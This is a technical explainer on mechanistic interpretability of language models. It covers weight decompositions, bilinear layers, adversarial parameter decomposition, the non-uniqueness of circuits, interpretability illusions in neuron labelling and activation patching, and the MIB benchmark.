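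$W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ the unembedding, so $T$ has one row for each token the head might attend to and one column for each token it might promote. If the entry for "France" and "Paris" is 1.5, a head that puts a weight of 0.8 on "France" adds 1.2 to the logit of "Paris", before normalisation. One head's table in GPT-2 small has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 64 because the head passes everything through 64 dimensions.

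Each row is the same whatever the current word is. Suppose the row for "France" raises both "Paris" and "French". "The capital of France is" should be followed by "Paris", and "People in France speak" should be followed by "French". But the current word affects only the attention weight, which scales the whole row, so this head always raises the two words in the same proportion. Some other component has to determine which of them the model predicts.

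The table also assumes that the head reads plain embeddings. That is roughly true in the first layer, but by the time a later head reads the vector at "Tower", the feed-forward layers have added much of the model's information about the Eiffel Tower, which the table leaves out. We can't build a similar table for a feed-forward layer by multiplying its matrices, because the activation function comes between them.

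### The strongest directions of a matrix

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into terms that each read one direction and write another:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i^\top b_i$$

The $i$-th term measures how far the input points along $a_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $b_i$ to the output. The $a_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $b_i$. Beren Millidge and Sid Black argued in a 2022 forum post that these directions are highly interpretable in transformers. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, list the post among early attempts to interpret weights this way and consider such methods limited.

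The right angles are one reason for caution. Take a matrix made of two parts. One reads the direction (1, 0) and raises "Paris", and the other reads (0.6, 0.8) and raises "Rome". A prompt about France produces the input (0.8, −0.6), and a prompt about Italy produces (0, 1). The table shows what each half of a decomposition adds to the scores of "Paris" and "Rome":

| | Prompt about France | Prompt about Italy |
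|---|---|---|
| The two original parts | (0.8, 0) + (0, 0) | (0, 0) + (0, 0.8) |
| The two singular directions | (0.4, 0.4) + (0.4, −0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) + (−0.4, 0.4) |

Both decompositions reproduce the matrix exactly. The original parts read directions that aren't at right angles, so singular value decomposition can't return them. It finds one direction that raises both cities' scores and another that raises one and lowers the other, and each prompt uses both directions. The original parts are preferable because each prompt uses only one of them, but we can learn that only from the inputs, not from the matrix itself.

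The unembedding is the easiest matrix to decompose this way because each $b_i$ is already a list of token scores. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) decomposed the unembeddings of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and listed the top 20 tokens for the 30 strongest directions. In GPT-OSS-120B, the top tokens for the strongest direction include punctuation and words such as "the" and "for", and those for another direction include programming terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". In Gemma, the top tokens for the strongest direction include fragments of English words with the long s, a letter resembling "f" that printers used before the nineteenth century. Training the models to follow instructions barely changed these directions in Gemma but substantially changed several in Qwen.

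A singular value measures how much the logits change if the final vector points in the corresponding direction, but not how often the vector does so. Miyashita takes the directions to show what a model is most likely to say, which can't be right for Gemma, since it rarely produces eighteenth-century spelling. The top 20 tokens are only half of each list, because reversing the signs of both $a_i$ and $b_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged and moves the bottom tokens to the top. The weakest directions matter too, since the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied write almost exclusively to them.

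### Feed-forward layers without an activation function

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, remove the obstacle inside the feed-forward layer. Their bilinear layer is a gated layer without the Swish function:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(xW_{\text{gate}} \odot xW_{\text{in}}\big)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The layer is still nonlinear, but its contribution to the logit of a token $w$ is now a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of input coordinates:

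$$\text{share}_w = x\,Q_w\,x^\top, \qquad Q_w = \sum_u (v_u \cdot d_w)\; w_{\text{gate},u}^\top\, w_{\text{in},u}$$

Here $d_w$ is the token's column of the unembedding, and $u$ runs over the neurons. Averaging $Q_w$ with its transpose changes none of the results and makes it symmetric, and every symmetric matrix splits into eigenvectors $e_i$ at right angles, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{share}_w = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(x \cdot e_i)^2$$

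Each eigenvector is an input pattern that raises the token's logit if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative. For example, a neuron that multiplies the first two input coordinates computes

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

so one pattern is "both coordinates have the same sign", which raises the logit, and the other is "they have opposite signs", which lowers it. For the input (2, 3), the formula gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. Direct logit attribution needs the neuron's activation from a run, whereas this formula holds for every input to the layer.

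Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. In a network trained on handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit hardly reduced accuracy. The eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues for "5" detected its top stroke and its lower curve. Pearce and colleagues also solved a known puzzle from the weights alone. In the puzzle, a classifier had been trained on a hidden rule to answer "true" if an image resembled a certain "1" or its negative. A single eigenvector in a bilinear version of the network revealed the target image.

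For a language model, they combined the method with features learned by sparse autoencoders and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted token after "not". A few eigenvectors also approximated many of the output features well, although this analysis depends on how good the learned features are.

Bilinear models reached the same loss as ordinary ones in the same training time, and a slightly higher loss with the same amount of data. The larger obstacle is that developers have to train a model this way from the start, and current models use SwiGLU. The formula also covers only one layer. The second layer's input already contains products from the first, so its output contains products of up to four coordinates of the first layer's input.

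### Splitting weights by how inputs use them

Parameter decomposition applies the lesson of the Paris and Rome matrix to a trained network by looking for parts of the weights that the network uses separately on different inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) sets out three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each part should be as simple as possible. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that part should change the output only on prompts that use the fact.

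Their attribution-based method gives each part a value for every weight in the network. It uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters on an input, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring parts, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It worked on toy networks whose structure the team already knew, including one that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. But a hundred parts take as much memory as a hundred copies of the network, and the results depended heavily on choosing the right $k$.

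*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced both features. It splits each matrix separately into rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another, like a neuron or a singular direction. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and they needn't be at right angles, so the method can separate overlapping features.

They train a second set of small networks to predict each part's importance $g_c(x)$ on the current input, instead of choosing $k$. Importance ranges from 0 (the part can be removed) to 1 (it must be fully present). During training, they multiply each part by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1, and the output should stay the same. They also penalise high importances. Removing some or all of a part with an importance of 0 should therefore leave the output unchanged.

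On toy networks with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10, the parts matched the true directions almost perfectly. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) then applied the method to GPT-2 small, using two sentences about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Two parts in the first feed-forward layer were important only at "obe" and "Bryant", and suppressing them made "basketball" much less likely while barely affecting "golf". Christensen and Smith suggest that the network may store Bryant's sport in that layer. The parts could equally help the model recognise his name, since any later lookup of his sport would fail if the model didn't recognise him.

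### Why the ablations are adversarial

Random ablations can miss a bad decomposition. Suppose that 100 parts all have a predicted importance of 0 on some prompt, but half of them add 0.1 to the logit difference and the other half subtract 0.1, for a total of zero. Multiplying each part by a random number between 0 and 1 would typically change the logit difference by about 0.3, because most of the effects still cancel. Removing only the 50 parts that add 0.1 would lower it by 5, so the parts do matter on this prompt, but random draws would almost never produce a change that large.

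Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the worst case. For each matrix, with $k_c$ and $v_c$ as the directions that part $c$ reads and writes, they use

$$W = \sum_c k_c^\top v_c + \Delta, \qquad W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\, k_c^\top v_c + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c(x) \le m_c \le 1$$

The remainder $\Delta$ is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. Training keeps it small and gives it an importance of 0. At each step, an adversary uses gradients to find the multipliers $m$ within the allowed range that change the model's output most, and training then adjusts the parts and importances to reduce that change. The method also keeps the random ablations.

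The adversary also rules out decompositions that merely memorize the model's outputs. Such a decomposition could have a separate part for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and has an importance of 0 on all others. It would pass a test that switches off all the unimportant parts at once, even though it doesn't explain how the model works. It fails when the adversary switches on parts for other texts.

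### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts. About 10,000 of these parts ended up in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model without the remainder. The last column gives the share of training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

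| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts multiplied at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The gap of 0.23 between the first and last rows amounts to losing most of what the model learned late in training. The output changed far more under attack. Its divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts still matter a great deal.

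The team compared the parts with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. For the same number of active units, the parts raised the loss less than the transcoders did under all three ways of counting units. However, the team had trained the parts to preserve the final output and the transcoders to imitate each layer. When both were trained for the same goal, the parts no longer did better overall, although they held up better than transcoders when tested on a goal they weren't trained for.

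The parts and transcoders differed more clearly when the team allowed more units. As the number of available parts rose from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the extra units, often by splitting one feature into several narrower ones. To test how readable the units were, the team showed a language model a set of texts, all but one of which activated the same unit, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The parts did about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the team ignored importances below 0.1.

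### From "princess" to "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used the adversary again to search for the parts this prediction needs, and found 150. They then traced the two strongest paths to the output.

1. At "princess", parts in the first feed-forward layer respond to female names and words about women, among other things.
2. In the last layer, attention copies this information to "lost". The query and key parts involved are active on almost every token, so this is a general habit of looking at recent words.
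3. An attention output part at "lost" raises "her". Without this part, the model's top prediction becomes "his".
4. Separately, parts in the third feed-forward layer respond to the verb "lost" and raise pronouns.

When the team repeated the search without the adversary, it returned only six parts, which lie on almost the same two paths. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the full model's. When the adversary chose how strongly to switch on the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce "her" on their own, but they are not the full circuit, because they leave out whatever normally suppresses other predictions.

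The 150 parts did better, with a probability of 0.443 under the same attack. But the two paths cover only a few of these parts, and the team doesn't claim to understand the rest. For "The prince lost", the corresponding parts were less specific to gender, and using them on the princess prompt produced "his". This suggests the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

### An edit by hand

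Since the parts are pieces of the actual weights, a researcher can change one and leave the others alone. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part in the third feed-forward layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the one it writes:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + k_c^\top\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_c)$$

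The new direction makes the model more likely to predict the letter "o", so it completes emoticons as surprised faces. Like a ROME edit, this is a rank-one change to a feed-forward layer's second matrix, but here the decomposition had already found the input direction that the edit uses.

For comparison, the team used LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices, to make the same change. With 947 examples, LoRA made the change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only ten, it had fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more in other text. The team chose emoticons because the model seemed to have parts devoted to them, so the edit shows that such changes are possible but not how often they would work.

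### Single matrices in larger models

Cao and colleagues tackled larger models in September 2026 by changing what the parts learn from. Their method, ASPD, trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix itself instead of the model's final prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(x \cdot k_c)\,v_c$$

A sparse autoencoder trained at the same time decides when each part is active, so each part corresponds to one learned feature. They decomposed one matrix from each of three models and gave the parts a similar odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 0.20:

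| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

They also removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature. In Qwen, this concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as much as removing random parts did. For the adversarial method, the figure was 0.9, slightly less than random removal.

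Cao and colleagues ran the adversarial method themselves, and its chance-level scores may mean that training failed on these matrices, not that the method found the wrong parts. The comparison also does not show that the goal has changed. ASPD drops the training terms that governed the weights and the ablations, and nothing in its remaining objective makes the parts add up to the original matrix. That requirement set parameter decomposition apart from other methods, and dropping it is part of how ASPD gains scale. Without it, ASPD is close to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show to be a special case of their framework.

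### Scale, cost and the existence of true parts

The largest language model decomposed so far under the full adversarial requirements has four layers. ASPD has decomposed all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts, but only one matrix of Qwen-3-8B. The adversarial method needs a lot of compute and memory even on a small model. Each part needs at least 1,536 numbers, so the four-layer model's 38,912 parts hold at least about 60 million, over twice as many as the 28 million weights they describe. Training also requires another network to predict the importances and repeated runs of the model for the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest reducing these demands by decomposing a model only for a narrow set of texts.

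A harder objection is that a network may have no true parts to find. Braun and colleagues themselves write of a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". In toy models, researchers can check the parts a method finds against a known structure, but even there the right answer isn't always obvious. For the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the attribution-based method split the second matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. The stochastic method treated the same matrix as a single unit. Its designers, several of whom had also built the earlier method, now think the split was wrong.

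There is no such check for a language model. Many sets of parts add up to the same weights, and the choice among them depends on a preference for few, simple parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a general measure of simplicity. Some of their rank-one parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along or against the direction the part reads.

Using an adversary doesn't settle the question either. False decompositions pass if it is too weak, but an adversary that is too strong can combine tiny, accidental effects of unused weights and reject a decomposition that most people would accept. Bushnaq and colleagues propose requiring enough robustness for the ablations people would realistically perform, so the right decomposition depends partly on how someone wants to use it.

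## How can a correct explanation be told from one that only looks right?

A decomposition can reproduce a model's weights and still be the wrong one, and circuits, labelled neurons and patched directions can also look right but be wrong. Suppose one researcher thinks a model completes "The capital of France is" by looking up capitals, while another thinks it picks the city people mention most often with the country. Both explanations predict "Paris", so prompts about France can't distinguish them. A prompt about Australia can, because the first explanation predicts "Canberra" and the second predicts "Sydney". Even if the researchers then agree that the model looks up capitals, they may disagree about which neurons it uses to do so.

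### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B), \qquad (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

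The two formulas give the same output for all four inputs, but their intermediate values differ. When both inputs are 1, both brackets equal 1 in the left formula and 0 in the right.

In one of two searches for explanations, the team tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept each remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. This left 85 circuits. For each, they listed the logic operations that its neurons' activations could represent, which gave an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit.

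The other search started from a formula and matched its intermediate values to groups of neurons. To test a match, the team changed a value in the formula, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. The proportion of tests in which they agreed is called interchange intervention accuracy. The team tried only two formulas, yet found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

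As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the formula search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations.

XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. The search also didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by an unnecessary part. But Méloux and colleagues found the same problem with more varied inputs, identifying 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

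They also discuss the reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. This is a good reply as long as the explanations give the same answer about whatever someone wants to predict. Two circuits that both compute XOR may give different predictions about what happens when a particular neuron is deleted, and anyone planning to edit the network needs to know which is right.

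### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for the same ambiguity in pretrained language models. Yavuz started with an example from Goodfire in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When researchers removed 18 specific neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

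Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 feed-forward neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (here "Simba") to the right one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

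Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. Changing the preference rarely required all twelve neurons. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed it had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preference.

Such separate subsets were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where it led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, but simple arithmetic would produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can lower the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons can overturn it, and the group contains four separate sets of three. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. Whether a group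 looks unique therefore depends partly on the size of the lead.

This is a small pilot by one author, who identified the separate subsets from logits without checking the text the models then generated. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. All the circuits were sparse and faithful, and in one of them no single connection was essential.

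### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers often name a neuron after the text that activates it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the name can depend on which dataset they search. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the final vector that BERT produces for a whole sentence, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer. The questions from the website Quora with the highest values for coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events on particular dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

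To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the team had chosen each set.

| How the team chose the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values for one coordinate | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

Across four datasets, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions had patterns just as often as coordinates, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a coordinate was special.

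The sentences that lie furthest in a given direction in BERT's vector space tend to share a topic, but the topic changes from one dataset to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how sentences are arranged in the space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the furthest sentences in a dataset tend to be neighbours on the same topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so a different group of neighbours lies furthest in each one.

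Some coordinates kept a meaning across datasets. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a coordinate's value for 27% of the word–coordinate pairs tested. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets. Geva's team named the neurons in its memory paper using only Wikipedia text, so some of those names might not hold for other kinds of text.

### A patch that uses an idle path

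Changing a model's output in the expected way seems like stronger evidence than a list of sentences. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can do this through a path the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

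The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for an input of 5. Along this direction, the two runs differ only in the ignored neuron, and the patch moves part of that difference into the idle one. The result could mislead us into concluding that the first two neurons carry the input.

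An explanation can match a feed-forward layer's output but be wrong about the activations that produced it, because different activations can give the same output. A feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so there are at least 2,304 independent ways to change the activations without changing the output. For example, if two neurons had the same value vector, raising one activation and lowering the other by the same amount would have no effect on the output.

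Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search to learn directions that were supposed to represent which name comes first. The method learns a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They learned one direction in the activations of feed-forward layer 8, which earlier researchers had found to contribute little to this task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the other.

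| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that relevant later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects, each large enough to reverse the average preference. In the feed-forward layer, removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect, and patching all the activations makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The learned direction in that layer works mostly through a path that is normally inactive.

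They found the same in GPT-2 XL for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They also showed that an edit made with a method such as ROME often has nearly the same effect as changing activations along one direction, so the edit could work through a normally inactive path in a layer that never stored the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and to much of the evidence. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that, with two possible answers, lowering the leading answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve its lead without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues had argued that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three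 components with as much influence as this patch could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that the directions for facts were trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the directions for names, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

The reply's main technical argument is that the test in the table's second row also rejects genuine directions. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length first gives 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the objection, which Wu and colleagues say it would strengthen.

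Even with rescaling, the misleading direction also passes the test in this network. The network has only one output, so removing the ignored part turns both directions into the same vector. The test can distinguish directions only if the layer has more than one output, as GPT-2's does.

Part of the dispute depends on which question one is asking. An idle path, which Wu and colleagues consider a real property of the network, shows what could change the answer but not what produced it on the original run.

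### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These disputes are hard to settle when each team chooses its own tasks and scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with four tasks: choosing between two names, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with fixed contrasting prompts that supply the replacement activations. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the test. For the name task, this set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

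Methods for finding circuits compete on two scores. Both use faithfulness, $f$, the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit preserves. Instead of judging one circuit, the benchmark measures a method's circuits at many sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the model's connections, the scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

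A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, as is a circuit–model distance (CMD) closer to zero. Suppose a method leaves out components that push against the right answer, so that its circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size. Its CPR is 1.2, which is higher than the 1.0 of circuits that match the model exactly, but its CMD is 0.2 instead of 0. CPR is therefore more suitable for finding components that help the model answer correctly, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes.

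Mueller and colleagues estimate the integrals from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. The formulas weight every part of that range equally, so circuits with up to 1% of the connections, which a person would find easiest to read, determine only 1% of either score.

The benchmark's other track evaluates methods that look for a particular variable inside an activation vector, such as the position of a name. Distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the vector's ordinary coordinates. For circuits, the best methods used attribution scores or learned which components to keep.

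*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits. Nonlinear methods substantially improved the results for finding variables. Like a trained lens, though, a more flexible method might compute a variable that the model never computes.

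A high score shows that a method found components that matter, but it doesn't test anyone's description of what those components do or show that the circuit is the only one. Mueller and colleagues can check whether a method found the right connections for only one model, which they trained to solve the name task with a known circuit.

### What stronger tests can rule out

Testing a method on **random models** shows how much of its result comes from the method or the text instead of the model's training. Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random matrices and still found a direction along which patching strongly changed the output. A successful patch in that layer is therefore weak evidence that training put the information there. The probing scores of Ye and colleagues are also weak evidence of this, because a random transformer scored nearly as high as a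 trained one.

Random neurons in a trained model are a weaker control because they can't show whether the chosen neurons' activations vary between questions. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for two-option questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so not just any 12 neurons would do. The result also held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other questions about capitals, the lead hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

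**Inputs outside the template** can rule out an explanation that fits only the sentences used to find it. The most useful inputs are those for which rival explanations predict different results, such as the prompt about Australia. Pythia's agreement circuit worked on Wikipedia sentences but failed when the template had an added adverb, so that explanation doesn't cover such sentences. New inputs that closely resemble the old ones are much weaker evidence, as with Yavuz's questions about capitals.

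Predicting the effect of an edit in advance guards against hindsight. Researchers who can choose the strength of an intervention after seeing the results have more chances to find a change that fits their labels. A specific prediction is also less likely to come true just because the edit damaged the model. In the *Lion King* experiment, activations from the simpler question reduced the right answer's lead by a median of 152% to 189%, depending on the model. Activations from an unrelated two-step question still reduced it by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may have been disruption unrelated to Simba. Gao and colleagues' prediction about missing brackets is more convincing because it was about a particular error.

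**Worst-case ablation** rules out a circuit that works only when the components outside it have convenient values. One example is the six-part circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues first found for "her". Researchers need to decide beforehand how strong to make the adversary that sets the outside components.

Two explanations based on separate groups of neurons could both pass all four tests, so it would help to report how many smaller or alternative groups have the same effect.

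### One token is not a completion

All these tests usually concern a single prediction, whereas a completion can contain hundreds. The model samples a token, adds it to the text and runs again, so the probability of a completion $y_1, \dots, y_T$ after a prompt $x$ is a product. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For GPT-2 small, each prediction has 157 component shares, so a 200-token completion has 31,400. Adding them up wouldn't give a simple explanation, because each step has different rival tokens and depends on the tokens the model has already written.

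Suppose that after "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "the" a probability of 10%, and random sampling picks "the". Direct logit attribution can help explain these two probabilities, but nothing in the model explains why "the" was drawn. If the model continues with "city of Paris", some of the credit for "Paris" now goes to attention heads that attend to "city", which wasn't in the prompt. The same answer now has a different explanation because the model generated other words before it.

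Correct explanations are harder to identify for reasoning models. If a model writes several pages of working and then repeats a number from them as its final answer, attribution at the last step may mainly identify the attention heads that copied the number. To explain the answer, we would have to trace the number back to where it first appeared, and then to the steps that led to it. We could test one of those steps by rewriting it and letting the model continue, but because continuations vary by chance, we would need many samples with and without the change.

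Some of Yavuz's results show that a changed token doesn't necessarily mean a changed answer. Asked which country contains the city where the Beatles formed, the patched Qwen3-1.7B wrote "Liverpool, England". This counted as a switch to the intermediate answer because it began with "Liverpool", even though it also named the right country. Asked where the painter of the *Mona Lisa* was born, the patched model began a sentence about Leonardo da Vinci being born, which could have gone on to name Italy. In such cases, the patch may have changed only the wording. Yavuz notes that the count covers only how an answer begins, not whether the right answer follows.

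Component-level results exist for fairly large models. Voita and colleagues classified neurons in an OPT model with 66 billion parameters, and Goodfire's example used a model with 32 billion. Lindsey and colleagues traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published. Miyashita analyzed GPT-OSS-120B, which is larger than the OPT model, but covered only its unembedding.

The most thorough tests come from much smaller models. Méloux and colleagues could list whole circuits only in networks with a handful of neurons, and Yavuz could test every subset only after narrowing each model to 12. The 32-billion-parameter model from Goodfire's example didn't fit in the GPU memory Yavuz had.
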